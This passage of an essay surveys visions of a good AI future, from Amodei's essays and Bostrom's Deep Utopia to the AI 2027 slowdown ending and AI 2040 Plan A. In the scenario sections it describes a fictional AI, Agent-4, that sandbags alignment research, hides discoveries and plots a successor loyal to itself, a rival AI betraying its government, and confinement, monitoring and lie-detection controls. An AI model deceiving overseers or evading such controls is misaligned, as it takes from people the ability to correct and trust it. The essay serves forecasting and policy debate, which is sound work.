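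He thought AI would eventually become too good and too cheap for this to last, and he could only guess at what would come next. One guess was a large universal basic income, like the one Rudolf and Florence describe, although he suspected that it would be a small part of the answer. Another was an economy run by AI systems, which would give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, based ultimately on human values. Machines would then decide how much everyone earned, which fits badly with the rest of the essay, where citizens govern themselves.

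By January 2026 Amodei was more worried about the near future. He predicts that AI will disrupt half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. When machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. He doubts that people can move to new kinds of work again, because AI is learning nearly all kinds of mental work at once and will probably be good at the new jobs too. He is also less confident that comparative advantage will keep people employed. If an AI system is thousands of times as productive as a secretary, explaining a task to the secretary may cost more than having the AI do it.

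His suggested remedies include better data on job losses, more philanthropy and higher taxes on the rich. Companies that have become enormously valuable might even keep paying employees whose work they no longer need. He and the other founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. But he describes all these measures as ways to gain time. In June 2026, Anthropic followed up with a policy framework on job losses and said it was prepared to back it with significant funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

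Amodei also worries about how extreme wealth affects politics. John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of annual US economic output, or about $600 billion today. Elon Musk already had roughly $700 billion when the essay came out, and Amodei thinks AI could create fortunes of several trillion. Democracy works partly because the economy needs ordinary people, who can strike or stop paying taxes. If the economy no longer needs them, politicians may stop listening to them. Rudolf and Florence had raised nearly the same worry about a prosperous middle class.

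He tells billionaires to support a well-designed tax now, because otherwise they will get "a bad version designed by a mob". This is a good argument while the mob has some power. But by his own account, the mob may lose that power as AI takes over the work, and billionaires would then have much less to fear. So if taxes are to pay for everyone's share of the new wealth, governments probably have to set them up early in the transition, before most people lose their bargaining power.

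### Vision or advertisement?

As Amodei had expected, some readers suspected that *Machines of Loving Grace* was advertising. A LessWrong reader replied that Amodei had written at length about health, peace and poverty, but that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on his website or Anthropic's. The reader called this a "heavily filtered" account of Amodei's beliefs, and thought it was to be expected from a company worth more than $10 billion.

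That criticism is somewhat weaker now, because *The Adolescence of Technology* discusses at length how AI might exterminate humanity. But the suspicion of advertising became harder to dismiss in November 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Amodei repeated his medical forecast in a video for investors. *Disease relics* (Reece, 2026) quotes him saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade".

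The date is about the same as in 2024, but the forecast is much simpler. In the essay, every prediction depended on powerful AI arriving first. Doctors might then learn to prevent Alzheimer's but perhaps not reverse it, and heart disease was among the conditions expected to be treated better. An investor who saw only the video would not learn that people who already have Alzheimer's might never recover.

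Amodei's financial interest is a reason to trust the long version of his forecast, which includes his reservations, more than the short one, though it doesn't make the forecast wrong. In the same clip, he argues that society will trust the company that handles the risks well and let it build the benefits. Reece, a software developer, found this the most compelling case yet for Anthropic's approach but doubted it would work. Too much "doom and gloom", Reece thought, could leave people unwilling to trust any AI company.

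## Would life still have a point if AI did everything?

Suppose Amodei's medical forecasts come true, AI systems stay under control and governments share the new wealth fairly. A 35-year-old accountant would then have perfect health, a good income and no work to do. Some people would love this life, but others think it would be empty. If they are right, even a safe and rich world might not be worth wanting. Amodei touches on this problem when he says that relationships will matter more once work matters less, and Bostrom has written a book about it.

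### From losing a job to losing the point

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes, but doesn't predict, that people will develop superintelligence safely and use it well. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he says people should spend most of their time on getting there without disaster, but somebody should also ask what comes next.

The next step is a *solved world*, in which AI can handle every practical problem at least as well as people can. Bostrom thinks such a world would take away the point of human effort in two stages.

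First, people lose their jobs. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted almost a century ago that people would by now be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps 25% less and have used most of the gain to buy more. Some of what they buy is valuable only because other people have less of it. Two billionaires can't both own the longest yacht, however much the economy grows, so people will always want more money. But that gives them a reason to work only if somebody will pay them, and nobody will if AI systems do everything better and more cheaply.

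Bostrom calls this *shallow redundancy*, and he thinks people could cope with it. They would need a culture of leisure, with schools that teach children to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation instead of preparing them to be useful.

The second stage, *deep redundancy*, is harder. Our accountant has no job, but she might take up running to stay fit and study Spanish to read Cervantes, and nobody else can do these things for her. In a solved world, tiny machines could exercise her muscles while she sleeps, and an AI could edit her brain so that she wakes up speaking Spanish. Even the effort she makes for her own benefit would then be unnecessary. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental" because nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose.

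People have never lived without things they have to do. Bostrom compares these tasks, such as earning the rent and brushing their teeth, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wonders whether people would turn into contented "pleasure blobs" without them.

### Five layers of reply

Bostrom is fairly optimistic and builds his reply in layers. Scott Alexander describes the layers, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, as answers for people with increasingly strict ideas of what counts as cheating.

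The bottom layer is pleasure. People in a solved world could safely feel wonderful all the time, and Bostrom suspects this might be the most important thing of all. He thinks people who sneer at it are imagining a drug addict on a dirty mattress, and might change their minds if they felt such pleasure themselves.

For anyone who wants more than a pleasant feeling, Bostrom adds rich experience, such as the joy of looking at something beautiful or understanding a deep truth. This is still passive, so the next layer is activity people value for its own sake. Alexander gives the example of an English aristocrat who walks the dog, drinks tea and reads Jane Austen by the fire. Nobody accuses him of cheating, even though he achieves very little.

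Some people also want something to aim for. They could set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer could carry the ball to each hole, so the goal has to include a rule against that. Someone in a solved world could likewise decide to climb Everest without having a machine carry them up. Climbers already make this kind of choice when they climb even though they could hire a helicopter.

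The last layer is for people who think golf doesn't really matter. Bostrom argues that some real purposes would survive because people want particular things from each other. A groom who asks an old friend to give a speech at his wedding wants the friend's own words, even if an AI could write a funnier speech. A tradition can work the same way, because a family hasn't kept up its rituals if it sends robots to perform them.

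Alexander finds some of this gimmicky. For example, one person could pledge to be miserable unless a second person climbs Everest. The second then has a real reason to climb, and the first has done a good deed by providing it. But the wedding speech doesn't have this problem, because the groom didn't ask for it to keep his friend busy. A purpose that comes from another person seems real if that person would have wanted the thing anyway.

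Bostrom also hopes that people would notice reasons for acting that are too faint to matter much now, such as honouring their ancestors or giving their lives a beautiful shape. He compares these to stars, which sunlight hides during the day. The idea is attractive, but nobody can check it while people still have more pressing reasons to act.

### Raising a child

Parenting is a good test because many people consider it the most meaningful thing they do, and doing it badly hurts someone else. Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligent AI could build "a perfect parent substitute". Parents who insisted on "DIY parenting" might then be slightly harming their child.

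If a three-year-old girl wakes up at night with a fever, the machine would reach her faster than her father, diagnose her correctly and never lose its temper. The first two layers of Bostrom's reply give him no reason to get up, since he could feel blissful in bed or admire the machine's tenderness from the doorway. The next two are worse, because she would get inferior care just so that he could enjoy looking after her or meet a challenge he had set himself of raising a child without help. A golfer can take on a handicap without hurting anyone, but this father's handicap would harm his sick daughter.

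Only the last layer helps him, because his daughter may want her father, not just whoever treats fevers best. In an interview with Johnathan Bi, Bostrom says that a robot might be better than a parent in some respects, but replacing the parent would lose the value of continuing an existing relationship. He thinks this could be true even if the robot looked exactly like the parent and nobody noticed the change.

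People already think this way to some extent. The couple next door may be kinder and more patient than a child's own parents, but people don't think the parents should hand the child over. That would change if the parents were putting the child in danger, so the argument works only as long as ordinary parenting does little harm.

It also doesn't justify everything that parents do now. The father has a good reason to sit on his daughter's bed and hold her hand, but no reason to guess the dose of her medicine. A newborn has no relationship to continue, so if machines looked after babies from the first day, a child might want the machine at night instead of her father. He would then have lost the purpose that was supposed to survive.

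### Is a purpose enough for a meaningful life?

Even if the father keeps his place at the bedside, some philosophers would say his life has lost much of its meaning. Hammerton (2024), reviewing Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, uses Thaddeus Metz's theory to explain why. Under that theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, and human lives don't meet this condition if machines would have produced it anyway. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate what is good, which people in a solved world would have more opportunity to do than anyone today. He offers his own theory of meaning, under which it can be enough.

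Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaningful lives in a solved world, but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend that theory against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that intense pleasure and beauty might make up for any lost meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh them against meaning, so a reader who thinks meaning matters more than pleasure will find little in the argument to change their mind.

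However, the alternative to a solved world is the present one, where many people do dull or dangerous jobs and watch their relatives die of cancer. Bostrom thinks that ending these harms might be reason enough to want a solved world. Life there could have somewhat less meaning than it does now and still be much better.

Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom imagines people with today's biology and desires in charge of a universe whose problems have all been solved, when anyone who lived to see it would change. Perhaps they would stop needing a purpose. But if a drug made the father happy to stay in bed, it would end his distress, and he might still have lost something.

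### A life of games

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a bolder answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). Its hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ants store food. In Suits's version, the grasshopper would rather starve than work, and he spends his last days defending play to his disciples.

Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his full definition, a player tries to bring about some result, follows rules that forbid the most efficient ways of doing so, and accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. A runner could reach the finish line sooner by cutting across the field, but she stays on the track because otherwise there would be no race.

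The Grasshopper then imagines a utopia where machines supply everything and people have no unmet needs of any kind. People could get anything they strive for without effort, so all striving has become a game. A man who likes carpentry can have a house instantly, but may choose to build one by hand. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, since it is what people would do if they didn't have to do anything.

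This conclusion doesn't clearly follow, because what people do when they have run out of problems may not be the best thing they could ever do. A surgeon overcomes obstacles as difficult as a chess player's and also saves a life. Suits seems to have seen this difficulty. Near the end, the Grasshopper has a vision in which people decide that life isn't worth living if it is only a game. They start to persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better and that old scientific problems need solving again.

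Alexander doubts that the games would stay interesting. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they would lift in two years, a weightlifting contest would have no suspense. The result might depend on who had missed a training session to attend their mother's funeral. This would spoil professional sport more than a Sunday run, because most amateur runners already know they won't win.

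He prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without any utopian technology. A climber who fell into a crevasse there would really die. But she might change her mind and scream for help, so the zone's designers would have to decide beforehand whether to rescue her. If they decided to, she would be playing a game again, without real danger.

In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work, because he thinks most jobs are bad for people and getting worse. He worries more that machines will take over the rest of life and make people passive. He considers two ways to avoid this. In the "cyborg utopia", people merge with machines to keep up with them. In the "virtual utopia", which he prefers, people stop competing with machines and devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits, in whatever kind of community they like. These pursuits don't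 have to involve virtual reality, so chess on a wooden board would count.

A common objection to such a life is that it would be fake. Danaher can answer that the players really would develop skills and make friends. A more serious problem is that people who had given up all high-stakes activities would depend completely on whoever or whatever ran the farms, the power stations and the police.

### What people would actually do

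Bostrom, Suits and Danaher mostly ask whether a good life would be possible, but people might not live one even if it were. Brennan (2026), in *Blahtopias*, worries about worlds that aren't horrible but are "just kind of blah", and quotes the writer Clara Collier on the court of Louis XIV at Versailles. The courtiers didn't need to work and could watch Molière's plays, but one of them, Saint-Simon, spent most of his life on disputes over rank, such as whether magistrates could wear a certain hat in front of dukes.

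A modern version would be a video feed that an AI tailors to each person's weaknesses. Brennan's friends reply that they would do something better, such as learning quantum physics or blacksmithing. Brennan agrees that they probably would, but thinks they are unusually creative and self-directed, and that most people need some help from the society around them. Children who grew up with the feed might never learn that there were other things to do.

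Brennan also takes seriously the objection that how people spend their time is nobody else's business, and doesn't want to stop anyone living in a way they actually like. But people who spend six hours on a feed often wish they hadn't. A society could help them without banning anything, for example by paying for choirs and sports clubs, or by requiring feeds to have a stopping point.

### Who keeps the power?

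In November 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper published the essay *What happens if we build it and nobody dies?*, a play on the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. She imagines that AI goes well and makes the economy a hundred or a thousand times bigger, but leaves most people with little to look forward to. She thinks people should use such powerful technology to build a world they are "actively eager to live in". Hanania (2026) finds this annoying, and in the subtitle of *Humans Were Never in Control* he tells people to stop demanding the impossible.

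His title is right if control means steering history on purpose, because people have never had much of that control for AI to take away. Nobody chose the Industrial Revolution, for example, and a weaver in 1800 couldn't have voted against it.

But people can have power without being in control. They have some now because the economy needs their work, which is why Amodei, like Rudolf and Florence, worries about AI taking over that work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that AI could also replace people as decision-makers, artists and companions, so people could gradually lose their influence even if no AI tries to seize power. These changes may reinforce each other, as companies that profit from replacing people use the money to influence politicians and public opinion.

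A person can worry about a world where AI does everything without worrying that life there would be pointless. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) says he has never worried about meaning. When he was out of work he read books, wrote code and saw his friends, and he would gladly do so forever on a universal basic income. He worries instead that a state might stop paying that income to people it no longer needs, and that if AI systems also fight the wars, a government could be as repressive as it liked.

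A policy that gives people a sense of purpose may do nothing for their power, and vice versa. Suppose a government invents millions of pleasant jobs so that people feel useful. The workers may be happier, but they would have no leverage, because nobody would notice if they went on strike. If every citizen instead received voting shares in the AI companies, they would have more power but would still need to find something to do with their time.

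The problem of power also has to come before the question of whether life has a point. People who find a rich world dull can experiment with clubs, rituals and utopia-free zones for as long as they like if they still have a say in how that world works. Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lose that say, the loss could be permanent.

Some people who build AI seem resigned to being ruled by it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule everyone, and thought this much better than everyone dying. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives Dean Ball's own views and not the company's, argues that this could happen without anyone planning it, because if human managers only slow a company down, competition will push its owners to let the machines decide.

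In a statement that Zvi quotes in full in *Being Against Handoverism*, Amodei calls handing government over to AI "a terrible idea", however efficient it might be. He is more open to AI driving cars and designing cancer drugs, though he adds that people may prefer to do some things themselves even if AI does them better. Zvi accepts that Amodei is sincere, but doubts that Amodei or anyone else building superintelligence has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge of the decisions.

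## How do detailed scenarios get from today to a good outcome?

Zvi may be right that nobody building superintelligence has a workable plan for keeping humans in charge. The most detailed attempts to imagine how humans could stay in charge come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It has written two scenarios in which people live through the arrival of superintelligence. In one, they narrowly survive a crisis with a lot of luck. The other is a plan for avoiding the crisis that depends on a deal between the United States and China.

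### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story about OpenBrain, an invented American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. The story splits into two endings in the autumn of 2027. In one, OpenBrain carries on at nearly full speed and humanity dies out. In the other, OpenBrain slows down.

By September 2027, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, and every week they make about a year's worth of progress on algorithms. But Agent-4 is misaligned, because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where somebody could check the answers. Its goals are to succeed at tasks and push AI research forward, and it treats everything else as an annoying constraint.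 It secretly plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

In *AI 2027*, the safety team finds only circumstantial evidence of this. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment research, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do it badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. But the probes give false alarms, and DeepCent is only two months behind.

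A whistleblower then leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes 6–4 to slow down. The rest of the technical story goes like this:

1. OpenBrain locks the memory that the copies of Agent-4 share. They now have to send each other messages in English, and weaker AI systems search these for lies.
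2. Several dozen outside experts join the company. They isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions. The versions can't agree on a story, and their contradictions reveal that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries about how AI systems work inside. OpenBrain shuts it down.
3. Researchers build Safer-1, which reasons in plain English. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can read its thoughts, so they would quickly notice a plot.
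4. By reading those thoughts, the researchers learn which training methods give a system the right goals. They use them to build Safer-2, which is aligned.
5. Humans can't follow the reasoning of the next system, Safer-3, but Safer-2 can. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence, in April 2028.

The story is weakest at the second and fifth steps. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is running OpenBrain's cybersecurity by the time anyone suspects it, yet the company is able to turn it off. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later scenario, explores what might happen if Agent-4 did not "go down without a fight". By the fifth step, AI systems have written most of the tests that are supposed to show Safer-4 is safe, and if the researchers made a mistake earlier, they will find out too late.

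The politics also turn out well mainly by luck. To stay ahead of China, the president uses emergency powers to take over most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors. DeepCent's AI is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two superintelligences agree on a treaty and show the Chinese government a harmless version of it. Both countries then replace their chips with ones that can only run AI systems that obey the treaty, which prevents a war.

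By 2030, poverty has disappeared, many diseases have cures, and people without jobs receive a basic income. A bloodless coup has brought democracy to China, and the United States in effect runs a world government. But the most powerful people on Earth are still the 10 to 20 executives and officials on the Oversight Committee, because they control the AI. The authors think the committee could hand that control to Congress or keep it forever.

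The authors don't recommend this route, and they describe its technical assumptions as optimistic. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that this ending was "overall more difficult" to write than the disaster. Their explanation is more specific than the imagination gap. They had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting point, with a deceptive AI already inside the company and a rival close behind. Success might be easier to describe in a scenario that starts a year or two earlier.

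Alexander later summed up the likely result of such a rapid intelligence explosion as "oligarchy or extinction" in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), which presents the group's second scenario.

### A plan instead of a forecast

The AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Its announcement, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction" and the least bad plan the group knows of. Readers can easily miss this because Plan A looks so much like *AI 2027*. Plan A describes the world year by year from now until 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details.

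Plan A deliberately makes one big wishful assumption, that the United States makes only good decisions. Other countries behave as they normally would, and try to cheat when it suits them. Plan A puts the chance that something like it will happen at no more than one in five. Alexander says it should serve as a "floor" for judging other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where the proposal would eventually lead, and whether that is at least as good as Plan A.

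In a podcast interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles:

- Buy time by preventing an intelligence explosion, so that AI improves every year but not at a wild pace.
- Make AI research completely transparent.
- Spread AI widely, so that no company or government is far ahead of everyone else.
- Keep the progress reversible, in case the deal collapses.

### Why the two countries make a deal

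In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if there were no deal. During the late 2020s, a series of frightening incidents convinces the US government that it is losing control. Alexander calls them "Mythos moments", after the model that Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because it was so good at hacking. Officials want to slow down but believe that China would then overtake them. So the president proposes that the two countries slow down together, under rules that each can check the other is following.

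China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. It is less obvious why the United States would give up its lead. Kokotajlo argues that superintelligence is dangerous even to the country that owns it. A misaligned AI could turn on the country that built it, which nuclear missiles are very unlikely to do. An obedient AI could also help a president become dictator at home, which missiles can't do.

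He imagines that hundreds of American and Chinese officials would be in touch with each other every day, rather than the leaders signing a treaty and going home. His model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War, when the two governments coordinated constantly even though they distrusted and spied on each other. That example is encouraging, but the allies were fighting an army that everyone could see, and in 2029 many officials may still doubt that misaligned AI is a danger.

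### How each side checks the other

Neither country trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat. It does this by keeping track of computing power, or *compute*, because advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips. Alexander describes how this would work:

1. The two governments take joint control of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can make sure that every chip goes to a licensed customer.
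2. They find the existing chips. Most are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and sales records help trace the others. The authors estimate that this would locate 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres. Each country sends auditors to the other's sites, where monitoring equipment shows whether anyone is training a forbidden system.

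The monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data centre, so if they are right, cost would not prevent monitoring.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, what they do in their research clusters, and what values they are trying to give their systems. Customers' conversations would stay private. This openness is meant to let outside researchers spot unsafe practices and to stop a company from secretly building an AI loyal to its chief executive. It is also meant to let weaker companies catch up by copying the leaders, and to give the leaders less reason to pay for research into better algorithms.

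*Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, explains that the plan deliberately relies on more chips for progress and slows research on algorithms, because a secret project can steal an idea more easily than a building full of chips.

If the deal collapsed after several years, the world would have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before, and the race would restart at a much higher speed. The two countries therefore agree to destroy the new data centres if the deal fails. To make the threat believable, some of China's data centres would be in Canada, where the United States could easily attack them.

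### From 2030 to 2040

Some people who fear superintelligence want to delay it by much more than ten years. The authors think a very long delay would be dangerous too, because agreements break down. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by Alexander's count.

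Cheating also becomes more dangerous with time. The authors calculate that if China hid 1.5% of its chips and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But chips and algorithms keep improving. A system that now takes a data centre the size of a small city to train might one day need only a university's computers, and inspectors couldn't watch every university in the world. Alexander adds that people face other dangers while they wait, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help to prevent.

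So the two countries try to go as fast as they safely can. In the early 2030s, they set a limit on how capable AI systems may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts and use them to work on alignment.

Nobody knows at this point whether the expert-level systems have the right goals, so the plan relies first on confining them. They run in guarded data centres with such slow connections to the outside that copying a system out over the network would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries watch everything the confined systems do and report anything suspicious to humans, who can also read the systems' reasoning. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned systems under strict conditions to find out whether they could escape. None of these measures would hold a superintelligence,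 so in this scenario nobody builds one yet.

The next task is to get honest work out of these systems. An AI that wanted to take over might produce alignment research that looked good but had a hidden flaw. Once researchers are confident that the work is honest, they can use it on an enormous scale. Kokotajlo imagines a billion AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed. In one calendar year they would do

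$$10^9 \times 100 = 10^{11}$$

researcher-years of thinking, or 100 billion. In the best case, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind, and prove that it is aligned or at least lets people correct it.

Even with so many researchers, Kokotajlo thinks a few months wouldn't be enough. Misaligned systems might hide their goals until they no longer need to, so people can't simply test for the problem and fix it. He also expects researchers to have to start over several times, perhaps with a different design. Some experiments may also take a fixed amount of time, as in Amodei's forecasts for biology. The year 2040 is therefore a guess. The plan lets the pause continue until alignment is solved, and Alexander would wait until 2100 if necessary.

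In the scenario, when everyone is very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". People still make policy and everyday decisions, but AI has the final say over things like nuclear weapons. If a president tried to launch missiles or carry out a coup, the AI would refuse. The systems start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

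This handover is hard to reconcile with the principle that progress should be reversible. If a president could easily take the missiles back, the AI couldn't stop a president who wanted to misuse them. The safeguard works only if it is hard to undo, so people have to be right that the AI is aligned when they agree to it. The handover is also close to what Amodei calls a terrible idea, although he was talking about handing over government as a whole.

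### Who has power and who has a job

Under the plan, each country regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek continue to train and sell AI. Because they all publish their research and stop at the same level, many end up with equally good systems. Kokotajlo compares the result to food with an ingredients label, where shoppers can see what is in it and buy a similar product from someone else.

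He also wishes that AI companies would automate other people's jobs first and their own last, because the order affects who holds power. A company that automates its own research first may have an army of AI geniuses before the public has seen anything like it. If AI spreads through offices and hospitals first, other people have time to learn what it can do and to get their own systems.

The word "slowdown" gives the wrong idea of what the 2030s would be like. The table combines dates and figures from Alexander, Rodriguez and Cox, and two other summaries, Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*

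| Date | What happens in Plan A |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| 2029 | The new president adopts the plan |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | 60 million AI agents run at 20 times human speed, and the US government starts paying everyone $25,000 a year |
| Mid-2030s | AI development pauses at the level of top human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
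| 2040 | Aligned AI gets the final say over weapons, and superintelligence arrives |

Countries limit their growth to one doubling a year by trading a fixed number of permits for compute. They do this partly to keep the peace. If the US economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would gain on the Chinese one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2.0}\right)^{10} \approx 9.3$$

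in ten years, and China might prefer a war to falling so far behind. For the same reason, the fastest growth happens in special zones that all the countries monitor. The authors' model has world output growing about 200-fold during the 2030s, which is between seven and eight doublings.

A "citizen's dividend" gives people a share of this. The payment rises with the amount of compute, from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Webull gives the 2035 figure as $1 million. The two figures may come from different versions, since the scenario was still being revised in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

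Kokotajlo thinks life would be materially wonderful, with cheap goods and new homes built by robots. He is less sure about the rest. He expects today's political factions to fall apart and new ideologies, some invented by AI, to replace old ones. Society would change more slowly than the technology, because humans would still think at their normal speed, but the change would feel very fast to them.

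The 8% figure raises again the worry that people will lose political power once the economy no longer needs their work. In Plan A, people still have votes, large incomes and access to the same AI as everyone else, and transparency makes a secret takeover harder. But the dividend depends on governments continuing to pay it.

### Would governments ever do this?

Most critics doubt that the politics would work. Zvi quotes Kyle Corbitt, who can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in their country, especially if the reason is that Canada is an easy target. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* suspects that much of the scenario is too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

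A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement raises a more specific problem. Researchers who worry about superintelligence see AI and China as a single issue, but a typical presidential candidate may see two unrelated ones. If AI companies become unpopular enough, candidates will compete to offer the simplest solution, which might be a government takeover of the companies. The reader points out that the United States once banned alcohol, so drastic policies are possible. A takeover would defeat much of Plan A's purpose because it would give one government control of the most powerful AI.

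*Additional research for Plan A* concedes that the plan probably won't happen, because it requires the US government to abandon the status quo. But it predicts that support for drastic action will grow as AI affects more people's lives. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the proposal as a call to "slow everything down". Zvi quotes Kokotajlo telling the Axios reporter that it's still worth recommending what would be good, even when the audience probably won't listen.

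Parts of the plan may also be useful on their own. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author, thinks verification and transparency would achieve a lot without the rest. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies mostly build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He also suggests smaller steps, such as requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research.

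Another objection is that a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken the Communist Party, whose leaders would decide whether to accept it. The plan's defenders answer that those leaders would lose even more if the United States got superintelligence first. That gives them a reason to want some deal, but they might still refuse one that made their AI research public.

In the scenario, much of the political will comes from AI. Voters and politicians learn to listen to trustworthy AI forecasts of which policies will work. This could help in the mid-2030s, but the most difficult decision, to make a deal with China and give up the lead, comes in 2029, before the public has had years to see whether the forecasts are reliable.

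### Could anyone enforce it?

The authors list secret projects among the plan's main uncertainties. They estimate with 80% confidence that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting clear evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. For comparison, OpenBrain's huge network of data centres in *AI 2027* has 2.5 million in late 2025.

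A secret project with that many chips would still be far behind the open ones if the deal starts early enough. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can take over all the coding in AI research. If governments waited until an intelligence explosion was under way, a secret project would begin with much better algorithms. Team members disagreed about these estimates while writing, so "more than a decade" is a rough guess.

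Tom Davidson, another researcher, thinks the plan piles up "dry tinder" because it lets countries build vast amounts of compute and relies on rules to stop them from using it for an intelligence explosion. If the rules failed, countries could redirect the chips very quickly. The authors' answer is the agreement to destroy the new data centres, but that would have to work just when the two governments had stopped trusting each other, and bombing a data centre could start the war that the deal was meant to prevent. The authors acknowledge that a version of the plan that limited compute instead of algorithms might be easier to enforce.

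Limiting algorithmic progress is hard because a regulator can't count ideas as it counts chips. Suppose a company in India publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot more pleasant to use, and the method also happens to make the system smarter. By the time American officials have understood the paper and complained, companies in three other countries may have copied it. Romeo Dean, who led the research on verification, has conceded that transparency alone won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown will have to come from regulators.

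### Too slow, or not slow enough?

Anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near has a good reason to reject Plan A, because it would impose large burdens to prevent something they don't expect soon. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the scenario so implausible that he struggles to know where to start. Zvi thinks Lee is wrong about superintelligence, but agrees that people who share Lee's view should oppose the plan. Economists who expect growth to stay at about 3% a year will also find the scenario's figures absurd.

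Alexander tells people who want faster progress that Plan A would bring it faster than most of them expect. Someone who hopes for a cure for cancer by 2050, for example, would get it by 2035. He acknowledges that this argument holds only if he is right about how powerful AI is about to become. If AI were going to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, the plan would delay them without any benefit.

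Nate Soares has the opposite worry. He thinks humans and AI systems working together on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. So he doubts Plan A would work as written, though he calls it the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He prefers Plan S, a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, but still sees some value in trying Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop.

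The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks it would be hard to win support for and unlikely to last. Some critics suggest dismantling the factories that produce advanced chips, so that restarting the race would take 10 to 20 years. The AI Futures Project accepts that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could be decisive in a world without data centres, though it would hardly matter in a world full of them.

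I think Soares's objection is the most serious of these, because the authors' safeguard against it is that governments may keep waiting. After ten years, governments would have a fragile deal, a rival that might be cheating, and billions of expert AI systems telling them that alignment was solved. They would be under great pressure to believe those systems.

### Does it spread power or concentrate it?

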